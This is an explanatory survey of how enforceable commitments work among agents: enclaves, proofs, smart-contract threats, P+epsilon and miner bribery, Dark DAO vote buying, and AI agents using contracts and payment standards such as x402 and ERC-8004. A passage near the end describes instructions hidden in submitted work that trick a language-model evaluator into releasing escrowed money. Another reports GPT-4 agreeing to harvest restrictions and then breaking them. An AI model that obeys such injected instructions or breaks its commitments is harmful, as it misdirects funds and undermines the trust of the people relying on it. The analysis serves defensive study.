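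For the dataset job, only an enclave on a rented server protects the medical records at an affordable price for the deal. Occasionally rerunning the job with a second provider would catch some forged reports, but that provider would also need an enclave, or it would see the records. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense when a large payment depends on one answer, or when neither side can accept the other's hardware.

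Proofs can also support an agreement between a developer and the public. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* were particularly interested in proving which version of a model is running, so that users and auditors can tell whether it is the version outside testers examined.

### What no proof of a computation shows

Like an attestation, a proof that the agreed model ran doesn't show that the model behaves well. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of secret models publish proofs of benchmark scores, including scores on safety tests. This comes closest to proving something about conduct. Users could be sure that a model got 990 of 1,000 questions right, but the proof wouldn't show how the model responds to a different question from a stranger trying to trick it.

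The program may also be wrong for its purpose. Allen and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants a car to stop at stop signs. A proof can show that the car ran its program correctly on the camera images, even if the program doesn't recognise stop signs.

A proof also cannot show that no other computation ran, because, as Grigor and colleagues observe, it authenticates a single computation of a fixed program. A developer that has promised not to train a larger model could prove every computation on its declared machines and still train the larger model on an undeclared one.

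## Can the same tools enforce threats, bribes and bought votes?

A client that can bind itself to pay 100 on delivery can also bind itself never to pay more than 61. In the dataset trade, the work costs the provider 60 and is worth 150 to the client. If the client commits first, and the provider can see that the commitment is irreversible, the provider must choose between a profit of 1 and no profit. A provider that cares only about money takes the 1, and the client keeps 89 of their joint gain of 90.

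The client used the commitment device to threaten to walk away, and that threat determined who gets the money. The client hasn't broken any promise, and the trade still takes place.

### Threats that carry themselves out

Ordinary threats are often empty, because carrying them out would hurt whoever made them. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give an example in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* One agent has a coin, which it can keep or hand over. The other can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. The first agent keeps the coin, because the second has no reason to destroy itself over a coin. But if the second agent can deploy a program beforehand that automatically starts the war unless the first agent hands over the coin, the first agent hands it over.

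*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) gives a general model of such contracts. It represents a deal as a tree in which each fork is one agent's decision and each endpoint gives every agent a payoff. An agent that deploys a contract cuts off some of its own branches before play begins, and the agents then play the game that remains.

Suppose the provider names a price, and the client accepts or refuses. Without a contract, the client would accept anything below 150, so the provider asks for 149 and earns 89. The client's contract stops it from accepting any price above 61. The provider's best move is now to ask for 61, which leaves the provider with 1 and the client with 89.

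Economists call the player who commits first a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described a dominant firm in this position in 1934. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to commit first is never a disadvantage, because the leader can always deploy an empty contract. Landis and Schwartzbach use the term *Stackelberg attack* for a commitment that changes how a game ends. In a two-agent game, a threat backed by such a commitment works if the punishment would leave the other agent worse off than giving in.

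The provider can't undo the client's threat by deploying its own contract later. If it binds itself to accept no less than 149, there is no deal and it loses its 1. If the provider had committed first, the client would have had to give in. Both therefore have a reason to commit quickly, or to pay the block producer to put their contract first.

If both commit before seeing the other's contract, the client can't pay more than 61, the provider can't accept less than 149, and they lose the whole 90. Hammond and colleagues are concerned about extortion and brinkmanship, which involve the same problem at higher stakes. In brinkmanship, each side raises the risk of a disaster for both and hopes that the other will back down first. Automatic commitments can take away the last chance to back down. In extortion, somebody demands payment for not doing harm, such as publishing the medical records in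 the dataset. The tools can enforce the threat by making publication automatic, but they can't guarantee that the records will stay private after the victim pays, because they can't prove that the extortionist has no other copy.

The client's threat in the dataset trade is harder to enforce in practice than in the model. A contract controls only the money inside it, so the client can still pay another 39 from a different wallet, and a provider that knows this may hold out for more. An attested agent that refuses any price above 61 has a similar weakness, because its owner can send a second agent with a higher limit. The threat also fails if another client will pay 100. It is most dangerous in a one-off deal where the provider has no alternative and the client really has given up every other way to act.

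### Which deals resist

Predicting the outcome of such a game can be very hard. An agent with 20 yes-or-no decisions can fix them in advance in over a million ways, and another agent's contract can respond differently to each. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that the problem is *PSPACE-hard* when the number of contracts is unlimited. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for all of those. There is a fast method when the game has only two contracts and agents can see every earlier move. An agent can therefore check a simple escrow for Stackelberg attacks, but perhaps not a market in which dozens of contracts react to each other.

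Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its outcome is the same no matter which players can commit or in what order. They checked two escrow designs and found that only one was resilient.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's contract was the one that failed. Both sides put down a deposit, and the contract compares the product's hash with the agreed one. Suppose the price is 100 and each deposit is 20. The provider commits to sending a wrong file unless the client commits to complaining about a correct one. A client that refuses gets the wrong file, complains, and breaks even. A client that obeys gets a dataset worth 150 for 100 and loses its deposit of 20 for the false complaint, which still leaves it 30 ahead, so it obeys.

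The provider gains nothing from this either, so the attack assumes a provider that will hurt the client when it loses nothing by it. But a provider that can make this threat could instead demand a side payment of almost 50 to leave the deal alone. A deposit above 50 would make obeying worse than refusing. However, Landis and Schwartzbach note that in the original version of the escrow, the provider can instead threaten to send an unreadable string, and that threat works whatever the size of the deposit.

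The attack also works only if the client can bind itself, so in this escrow the client is safer without a commitment device of its own. If only the provider can deploy a contract, the provider has to send the file before the client decides whether to complain, so it can't make sending the file depend on that decision.

Schwartzbach's design, in which an arbiter settles disputes, was the one that passed. A false complaint is risky for the provider too. With a wager of 100 and an arbiter who is wrong one time in ten, an honest provider earns an average of 80 from a disputed sale instead of 100, so it has no reason to provoke a dispute. The proof covers only the moves inside the escrow, so it doesn't rule out either side using a threat to set the price beforehand.

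A third party can sometimes protect the victim, but only by committing before the attacker does. Suppose an insurer promises the provider 10 for turning down any offer below 71. An offer of 61 would earn the provider only 1, so the client has to offer 71, and the insurer never pays. If the client has already bound itself to pay at most 61, the same promise would cost the insurer 10 without getting the provider a better offer. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that if agents can already use commitments to change how a game ends, letting one more agent commit last doesn't make the game resilient.

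Agents can also use commitments to collude against a third party. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach studied users who compete for space in a block. The first user can make a commitment that gets its transaction in for free and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users benefit, and the block producer loses its fees.

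### A bribe that costs nothing

Suppose 101 voters decide whether a courier delivered the hard drive, and each voter on the winning side earns 10. Voters who expect the others to be honest earn more by being honest too. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explains how a briber could overturn this, an idea he credits to Andrew Miller. The briber locks money in a contract that pays 11 to everyone who votes falsely, but only if the truth still wins.

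| | Voter tells the truth | Voter lies |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 10 | 11 from the briber |
| Falsehood wins | 0 | 10 |

Lying pays more in both rows. If all the voters reason this way, the falsehood wins, they collect their normal reward, and the briber pays nothing. Voters don't need to expect the attack to succeed in order to lie, because the briber bears the risk that it fails.

The attack works only if the voters believe that the briber will pay and the contract has access to each voter's vote. A contract holding 550 is enough to convince the voters, because the true answer can't win with more than 50 false votes against it.

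Bribery works reliably only if voters care about nothing but the money from this vote. Many have other reasons to be honest, such as a conscience, a reputation, or tokens that would lose value if people stopped trusting the system. Buterin suggests that altruism may be why some systems survive even though they are vulnerable in theory. An AI agent told to maximise its owner's earnings might be less altruistic than a person.

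Finally, the voters must not coordinate against the briber. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that plain majority voting may be somewhat resistant to the attack. The arithmetic partly supports this. If 51 voters tell the truth and 50 lie, the truth wins and the briber owes 550. A truthful voter has no reason to switch sides, because the falsehood would then win and the voter would still earn only 10. Together the voters would earn 1,060, compared with 1,010 if they all voted the same way. But every voter would rather be one of the 50, who earn 11 each, and someone has to decide who gets those places. Buterin considers having each voter choose at random instead, but finds that a voter does better by always choosing the false answer.

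He prefers a remedy he attributes to the economist Paul Sztorc, in which voters put down large deposits and those in the minority lose more the closer the vote is. If a voter could lose 200 in a close vote, the briber would have to promise each false voter more than 210 and lock up over 10,500 instead of 550. A successful attack would still cost the briber nothing, but fewer people could afford to try it.

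Another idea is to let the next vote decide who deserved the rewards in the current one. A briber could then actually pay to corrupt a single vote far in the future. Voters who expected this would have a reason to go along with the bribe in every earlier vote.

The system can't detect bribery from the result of the vote. The Ethereum Foundation's *subjectivity exploitability tradeoff* (2015) gives the example of an 80–20 split, which could mean that an honest majority outvoted liars or that a bribed majority outvoted honest voters.

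### Bribing the people who run the blockchain

Bitcoin's block producers, known as miners, are voters too, because they choose which version of the ledger to extend and get paid only if other miners choose the same one. When Buterin wrote, a block earned its miner 25 bitcoin. A briber could promise 25.01 bitcoin to anyone who worked on a false version, payable only if that version lost, and by the same reasoning all the miners would switch to it. Bitcoin has survived, but Buterin considers it less well protected than a system with deposits, because a miner that backs the wrong version loses only its reward.

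*Smart Contracts for Bribing Miners* (McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn, 2018) presents contracts that pay miners automatically for leaving out transactions, rewriting recent history or disrupting a rival currency. In bribery, as in the dataset trade, neither side wants to go first, and a contract solves that problem.

*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) extends this to Ethereum's validators. It describes three markets in which a briber can pay validators to support a competing chain, to influence the random numbers that Ethereum relies on, or to stop validating, which increases the briber's share of the remaining validators. In the paper's model, the best bribe for leaving is 9.23 ether per validator, or about $34,000. The paper treats this as affordable, but the total would be much less so. If there were a million validators and the briber controlled 30% of them,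 100,000 others would have to leave for the briber's share to reach one third, which would cost about $3.4 billion.

Having many small block producers doesn't necessarily make bribery more expensive. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) revises an estimate by Budish, who assumed that a briber must compensate miners for what they would lose if the attack succeeded. Suppose each of 1,000 equal miners would lose 10,000. On Budish's assumption, bribing 501 of them costs about 5 million. But if one miner's participation raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, that miner's expected loss from joining is 100. The briber may then need only about 50,000.

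Bribery can also defeat an atomic swap. Once Alice has collected Bob's florins and revealed the secret, Bob has until the deadline to use it to claim her guilders, worth 100. If she can keep his transaction out of every block until then, she gets her guilders back and keeps the florins. *MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2021) analyses this attack. For example, Bob might offer a fee of 1 while Alice offers 30 to whoever processes her refund after the deadline, with every block producer making at least 5% of the blocks.

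In the last block before the deadline, the producer can take Bob's 1 or keep at least a 5% chance of getting Alice's 30, which is worth at least 1.50, so it leaves Bob out. The producer of the previous block can predict this and does the same, and so on back to the first block. A later deadline doesn't help Bob if all the producers think this way.

Offering a higher fee helps Bob. Alice can't profitably offer more than 100, and a 5% chance of 100 is worth 5, so a producer with 5% of the blocks would always prefer a fee above 5 to the bribe. Bob has to offer larger producers proportionally more, but he needs only one producer to accept. He also has to notice the bribe in time.

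Tsabary and colleagues proposed a contract that lets the block producer confiscate the money if Alice tries to get a refund after the secret is public, so she gains nothing by blocking Bob. But Wadhwa and colleagues (2022) showed in *He-HTLC* that a producer and a dishonest party could agree to share the confiscated money.

### Contracts that pay for crimes

Criminals who don't know each other can't sue over a broken deal, so a smart contract that enforces the deal is especially useful to them. In *The Ring of Gyges*, Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016) studied contracts that offer strangers a reward for leaking secrets, stealing cryptographic keys or committing physical crimes. They looked for designs that pay the offender if and only if the crime takes place. They were warning about what was becoming feasible, and did not document real cases.

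Criminal contracts have the same limits as lawful ones. A program can check mathematically whether a stolen key is the right one, so a contract can buy it without outside help. For a physical crime, the contract needs an oracle to report what happened and some way to tell who did it. Oracle operators can refuse to serve such contracts, and their reports give the police something to investigate.

Juels and colleagues also discuss letting an authority or a vote of users disable criminal contracts. Arbitrum's Security Council already has a power of this kind. Such a power can also be used to stop lawful contracts, such as one that pays for a dataset, so this defence weakens lawful commitments too.

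### Votes for sale

Many blockchain projects are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which the holders of a token vote on rules, spending and appointments. LobbyFi runs an open market in these votes. Holders lend it their voting rights but keep their tokens, and they can take the rights back at any time. For each proposal, LobbyFi sells the combined votes at a fixed price or by auction.

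Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that LobbyFi's team sets the price of votes. If a proposal clearly benefits someone, the price is usually about 1% of the expected gain. The team can also refuse to sell votes on proposals it considers harmful, in which case it votes against them.

LobbyFi's largest test was a spring 2025 Arbitrum election for three seats on a committee overseeing a new operating company. According to *DAO Discussion*, a forum post by the Arbitrum Foundation, somebody paid 5 ether, or about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes. The tokens that carried those votes were worth about $6.5 million. LobbyFi had estimated a seat's pay and bonus at 66 ether.

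All the bought votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he hadn't asked for them. He came fourth with 26.3 million votes, according to the final count in Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*, so he didn't get a seat. Without the purchase, he would have had about 7 million and come sixth, if nobody else had changed their vote. Patrick McCorry, one of the researchers who had designed the contracts for bribing miners, came first.

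The purchase did affect how others voted. SEEDgov, which votes on behalf of token holders, wrote that it stopped choosing the candidates it thought best prepared and started voting tactically. It believed most other delegates were also concentrating their votes to get their candidates past 20 million.

Vote buying also led Arbitrum DAO to drop a rule that let candidates give themselves at most a third of their own votes. *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures*, which members later approved, removed this limit because a candidate could send money to a new account and buy more votes there.

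Votes on less prominent questions have sold for far less. In an earlier Arbitrum decision, about 20.1 million votes sold for 0.0652 ether, or roughly $130. On several occasions, about a million votes cost under $20. A holder who wasn't going to vote anyway loses little by selling. Almost all of LobbyFi's Arbitrum votes came from a single wallet.

These prices matter for oracles that rely on token votes. An attacker that needs the votes of $6.5 million worth of tokens may not have to buy them if it can rent the votes for $10,000. Holders would presumably charge much more to vote for a false verdict that could make their tokens worthless or expose them to UMA's fines. But estimating the cost of an attack from the price of the tokens may still give a figure that is far too high.

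The Arbitrum Foundation wrote that it would discourage vote buying if it could decide alone. Most members who replied opposed a ban. They argued that votes already change hands through private deals and borrowed tokens, and that a public market at least shows who paid and how much. One member objected that LobbyFi's customers had an unfair advantage. Arbitrum counts the tokens that voters hold when a vote opens, so buying tokens later gives no extra influence over that vote, but anyone can still rent votes from LobbyFi.

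In other projects, paying for votes is routine. Some systems let token holders vote on which projects receive newly issued tokens, and the projects pay holders for their votes. Colebrander and Nave report that Hidden Hand, a market for these payments, had processed $35 million.

### Votes sold in secret

Arbitrum's delegates could respond to the purchase because they knew about it. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels, 2018) describes a way to hide such sales. A *Dark DAO* is a group that buys votes through enclaves. The enclave restricts how the seller can use its voting key (key encumbrance), which guarantees the buyer the vote and the seller the payment. To everyone else, the votes look like those of unconnected voters. Even the person who set up the group may not know how many votes it controls.

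In the Arbitrum election, a Dark DAO could have delivered the same 19.3 million votes from many accounts, and SEEDgov would have had no reason to change its plans. A successful Dark DAO leaves no public trace, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how common such sales are.

Anyone who buys votes in secret also has to trust the chip makers. If sellers run the enclaves on their own servers, a seller who can extract the keys could take the money and vote as they like. Attacks such as TEE.fail therefore make Dark DAOs less reliable, as they do with honest commitments.

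### Defences and their limits

A secret ballot makes votes harder to sell if voters can't prove afterwards how they voted. Cryptographers call such a ballot *receipt-free*. It defeats the zero-cost bribe because the contract can't detect who voted falsely. Arbitrum's elections are secret only until voting closes, when all the votes become public, so a buyer can wait until then to pay. Even a receipt-free ballot doesn't stop a buyer whose enclave controls the seller's key, because the enclave casts the vote and the buyer needs no receipt. It also doesn't stop a buyer from paying people not to vote, if others can see who took part.

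Kelkar and colleagues developed complete knowledge, the proof that a key has no hidden restrictions. If a voter has given this proof, a buyer can't be sure of controlling the voter's key. One version uses an enclave that gives its owner the key without restrictions. Another uses miners' specialised chips, which can process the key far faster than an enclave could. The proof doesn't stop voters from voting as a buyer asks and then collecting the money, which is easy when ballots are public. It also doesn't affect LobbyFi, whose suppliers openly hand over their voting rights.

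Either a majority or a judge must decide who deserves a penalty. Sztorc's deposit scheme penalizes voters in the minority, who include the honest voters if the bribe succeeds. The Arbitrum Foundation suggested disqualifying votes when there is proof they were sold, and having trusted people hold any money a proposal awards until the votes have been checked. Several members replied that sellers would then hide their sales or use new wallets.

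Longer delays give people time to react. Arbitrum waits eight days before carrying out a technical upgrade approved by a vote, and the Security Council can veto the upgrade during that time. The delay protects against a bought vote only if the Council notices the purchase and acts on it.

In an atomic swap, a longer deadline helps Bob if some block producers refuse bribes. If they make 1% of the blocks, the chance that one of them makes a block is 87% within 200 blocks (40 minutes on Ethereum) and over 99.99% within 1,000 blocks (a little over three hours). But a longer deadline also keeps Alice's guilders locked for longer if the swap falls through.

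## How do AI agents use these tools so far?

In laboratory games, AI agents readily sign binding contracts and usually do better with them. But in all of these experiments, the program that runs the game also enforces the contract. On real blockchains, most of the activity that researchers had measured by mid-2026 was small payments not tied to any contract, mostly between linked accounts.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

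In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell trained groups of two, four and eight selfish agents in five games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma for *n* agents, in which each gets 1 if all defect and *n* if all cooperate. Without a contract, eight agents earn 8 in total, though they could earn 64 by cooperating. An agent that defects while the other seven cooperate gets 9 instead of 8, so any fine above 1 makes defecting worse for it than cooperating. With contracts, groups of all three sizes reached the maximum.

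Some games needed payments rather than fines. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, but cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents just look for apples. A contract let the others pay the cleaner up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. In a traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 for every moment of delay and the cars in front lose only 1, so the ambulance can pay them to let it through.

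Ordinary training fell short in the game Cleanup with four or eight players, probably because the agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers then trained agents on random contracts before letting them propose their own. In nearly every complex game, this method did at least as well as a single controller running all the agents.

In the paper's theory, the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain, because the others accept anything that leaves them no worse off. The experimental results are totals, so they don't show how the agents split the reward. Letting agents take turns proposing can lower the total reward, because an agent may steer the game toward a position from which it can reject the other's offer. A cap on transfers makes the split fairer but may rule out the best contract.

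### Language models that negotiate contracts

Flashbots, an organisation that studies MEV, funded a similar study with the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Flashbots' *FRP-38* reports large gains in simple games and mixed results in harder ones, but gives no figures. The contracts came from a fixed menu, and the simulation collected the penalties.

One of the harder games was Harvest, in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so stripping an area ruins it for everyone. GPT-4 sometimes agreed to restrictions on picking nearby apples, picked them anyway and paid the penalty. The other models declined contracts more often. Flashbots interprets GPT-4's behaviour as pro-social, but agreeing to a restriction and then paying to break it may just be bad planning.

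Newer models are more selfish without a contract. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, paired six models with each other in four games and found that recent ones consistently defected when they played only once. The researchers then tested four remedies: repeated play, reputation, a mediator that acts for the agents, and contracts that move payoffs between them. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. Repeated play lost much of its effect when partners kept changing, as they would among strangers.

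One of the games resembles the dataset trade. Two agents get 10 each if the first invests and the second shares the proceeds, but 0 and 20 if the second keeps everything. Without a contract, the first agent doesn't invest and each gets 4. If a contract makes the second agent pay 11 for keeping everything, it would end up with 9 instead of the 10 it gets by sharing, so it shares. Here too, the simulation enforced the contract just by changing the payoffs.

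The models mostly cited self-interest to explain their choices. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the highest-earning models became more common, cooperation under the four remedies increased. This suggests that contracts don't depend on models being kind, as long as enforcement works.

Agents can also promise each other a share of their rewards, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) analyse mathematically. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If each agent has pledged a third of its reward to the other, a lone defector keeps 2, the same as it would get by cooperating. A slightly larger share makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. In some games with many agents, each would have to give away almost all of its reward for this to work.

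### Contracts in code and in plain English

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own contract terms. Two copies of the same model cross a small board, and each move uses up a chip of the square's color. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, plus a few green ones for the start and goal. A player gets 20 points for finishing and 5 for each chip it has left.

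The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without a contract, they failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

In one version of the game, another language model turned the negotiated terms into a short program, which both players had to approve. The game then moved the chips automatically, and a player that didn't have the chips it owed scored zero. Average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two of the other's chips, both players finished 79% of the time with a contract and 61% without one.

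Players with contracts in plain English did worse on those boards than players with no contract, with both players finishing only 46% of the time. A judge model read the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the contract covered the move. The English contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, roughly 2.6 of the 4 the players needed. But players with an English contract made fewer extra deals afterwards, often because they thought the contract was enough.

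On boards where one player could finish alone, the coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This is the opposite of the theoretical prediction that whoever has the power to propose takes everything. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player failed to find profitable routes. When the players bargained over points instead of squares, the contracts were much less equal, and a stronger player that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained 7.4 points on average.

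Most models played each board only once, always against a copy of themselves. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may bargain harder.

### How the payment standards fit together

To hire an unfamiliar agent outside the laboratory, an AI agent has to find it, judge whether to trust it, and pay it. Different standards cover different steps.

| Standard | Purpose | What it enforces | Status in the first half of 2026 |
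|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Pay for a web request | The payment, but not the delivery | In wide use |
| ERC-8004 | Record identities, reviews and independent checks | An owner can't review its own agent from the same address | In use, except for the independent checks |
| Agent Commerce Protocol | Negotiate a job and hold the money | Payment waits for an evaluator's decision | In use on the Virtuals platform |
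| ERC-8183 | Provide a general version of that escrow | Payment waits for an evaluator's decision | Draft |

An x402 payment takes four steps.

1. The agent requests some data, and the server replies with the web's code for "Payment Required", a price and an address.
2. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a token backed by dollars.
3. A service called a *facilitator* submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
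4. The server sends the data.

If the server sends junk, the protocol provides no refund. The client is in the same position as if it had paid 100 for the dataset in advance.

The Agent Commerce Protocol comes from Virtuals, a company whose platform hosts AI agents. Mao, Wang and colleagues describe it in a 2026 survey of security in agentic commerce, also titled *SoK*. Under the protocol, agents sign an agreement, put the payment and the finished work in escrow, and wait for an evaluator to compare the work with the agreement. The escrow then pays the provider or refunds the client. ERC-8183 grew out of this protocol and lets developers add contracts, for example to pay in stages or take bids.

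The standard's proposers justified it by citing over $3 million in transactions that agents on the Virtuals platform had made with each other without escrow or verification. The figure is unaudited, and because Virtuals has its own escrow protocol, it is hard to explain unless many agents bypassed that protocol.

Another system, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo, locks money for a whole session. The buyer signs a voucher for each purchase, and the seller knows the funds are there. This guarantees payment, but the buyer still has to judge the quality of what it gets.

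### Who pays whom through x402

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied every x402 payment they could identify on Base, a network built on Ethereum. In the 280 days to 23 June 2026, they counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. They then traced where the money came from and where it went afterwards.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
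|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets accounted for most of the first row. They paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest group in the second row, which the researchers call lnpay after its web address, had 337 wallets that started with $40 or $50 each. They sent 31.6 million payments to the group's own collecting account, and 98% of the $415,765 that the account received went back to the original funder.

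Inflating the count this way costs the operator almost nothing, because the facilitators pay the fees. The fees totaled about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. A high count can also attract rewards and publicity.

The second row may include some real business. A company that manages wallets for many customers' agents would also fund them from one account, and its internal transfers might reflect real purchases. Counting everything in the second and third rows as real, genuine spending was at most $20.3 million. But only $187,861 from the third row, or about $670 a day, demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalogue of x402 sellers.

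The catalogue also offers less than its size suggests. Its 25,163 listings on Base lead to just 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, about half responded with a request for payment.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) reports a much smaller total for Base, 11.6 million payments worth $639,049, but it tracked 21 facilitators, while Ling and colleagues tracked 30. It also found 84,314 sellers and only 16,892 buyers, which is odd for a market in which agents are supposed to compare sellers. Neither total shows how many buyers were AI agents, since ordinary scripts can make the same payments.

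### Empty identities and bought reviews

ERC-8004 is meant to help an agent decide whom to trust. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to Base and BNB Smart Chain. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all ERC-8004 registrations and reviews on the three networks up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
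| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid file that named a service. Many of the others were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file, and nearly half had been registered in batches. Some of this is harmless, because platforms register identities in bulk for their customers. An identity is a transferable token, so someone who buys one can acquire the agent's good reviews with it.

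Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by finding accounts that were first funded from the same source. Honest customers of the same exchange or wallet company could leave a similar trace, so some of the flags may be wrong. But accounts in the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like a script than independent customers.

The flagged share is one reason to distrust the reviews. Another is that between 98.7% and 100% of them came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment x402 uses.

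The standard's built-in summary is also easy to manipulate, because it takes a plain average and sets no sensible limits on scores. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, a single review can move the average to any target τ if its score is

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One review with a score of about −155,000 would bring that down to zero.

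Limiting scores to a range of 0 to 100 would help only a little. An agent with four reviews averaging 80 could reach 90 with four new reviews of 100, which would cost about one cent on Base. The median agent needed just one new review. The standard includes a warning against averaging everyone's reviews, and users are meant to choose which reviewers to trust, but no established service for rating reviewers existed yet.

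ERC-8004's third registry, the part most relevant to binding commitments, would record independent checks of an agent's work. A checker could submit an enclave's attestation, a zero-knowledge proof, or the result of repeating the work with a deposit at stake. Xiong and colleagues found no live version of this registry on any of the three networks.

### The evaluator who releases the money

Escrow under the Agent Commerce Protocol and ERC-8183 depends on the evaluator. Mao and colleagues note that evaluators make it possible to trade work that can't be checked with a fixed test, but also give attackers a new target.

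Suppose an evaluator earns 2 for judging the dataset job. A provider that sends junk saves 60, so it can offer the evaluator almost 60 to approve it. If the evaluator expects 30 more jobs at the same fee, its expected loss from taking the bribe is 60 only if clients are certain to discover it. A client that already has the dataset can also offer the evaluator up to 100 to falsely reject the work. The Agent Commerce Protocol reduces the risk of client bribes by holding the work in escrow along with the payment.

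The provider may not need to bribe anyone if it secretly runs the evaluator. On Base, it could give its evaluator a hundred perfect reviews under ERC-8004 for about 27 cents. If clients chose evaluators by their average score, they might well pick this one.

Instructions hidden in the work can also trick a language model acting as evaluator. Mao and colleagues describe more generally how such instructions can lead to an unauthorised payment. An evaluator's approval releases the money, so the only step needed is to get it to approve.

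A deposit would give the evaluator more to lose, but its owner could start again under a new identity after getting the deposit back. For work that a program can test, the agents could avoid the problem by using an attested program as the evaluator. They would still have to check the escrow contract for flaws, which AI models are increasingly good at finding.

### Enforced commitment or plain payment?

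On this evidence, very little of what agents do on blockchains involves an enforced commitment. The $44.1 million that Ling and colleagues traced, only part of which was real, was all plain payment. ERC-8004's reviews involve no money at stake, and its registry for attestations and proofs had not opened. Jobs on the Virtuals platform are the clearest exception, but neither Ling and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues measured how many used escrow or how often an evaluator refused to release the money.

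Plain payment makes sense for most of these purchases. A client that pays 32 cents for bad data loses only that and can buy elsewhere next time, much as in Schelling's advice to divide a bargain into small parts. It would make no sense to pay an evaluator a fee of 2 to protect such a purchase. Escrow becomes worthwhile for larger jobs, like the dataset priced at 100, but there is little public evidence so far that agents hire strangers for work of that size.
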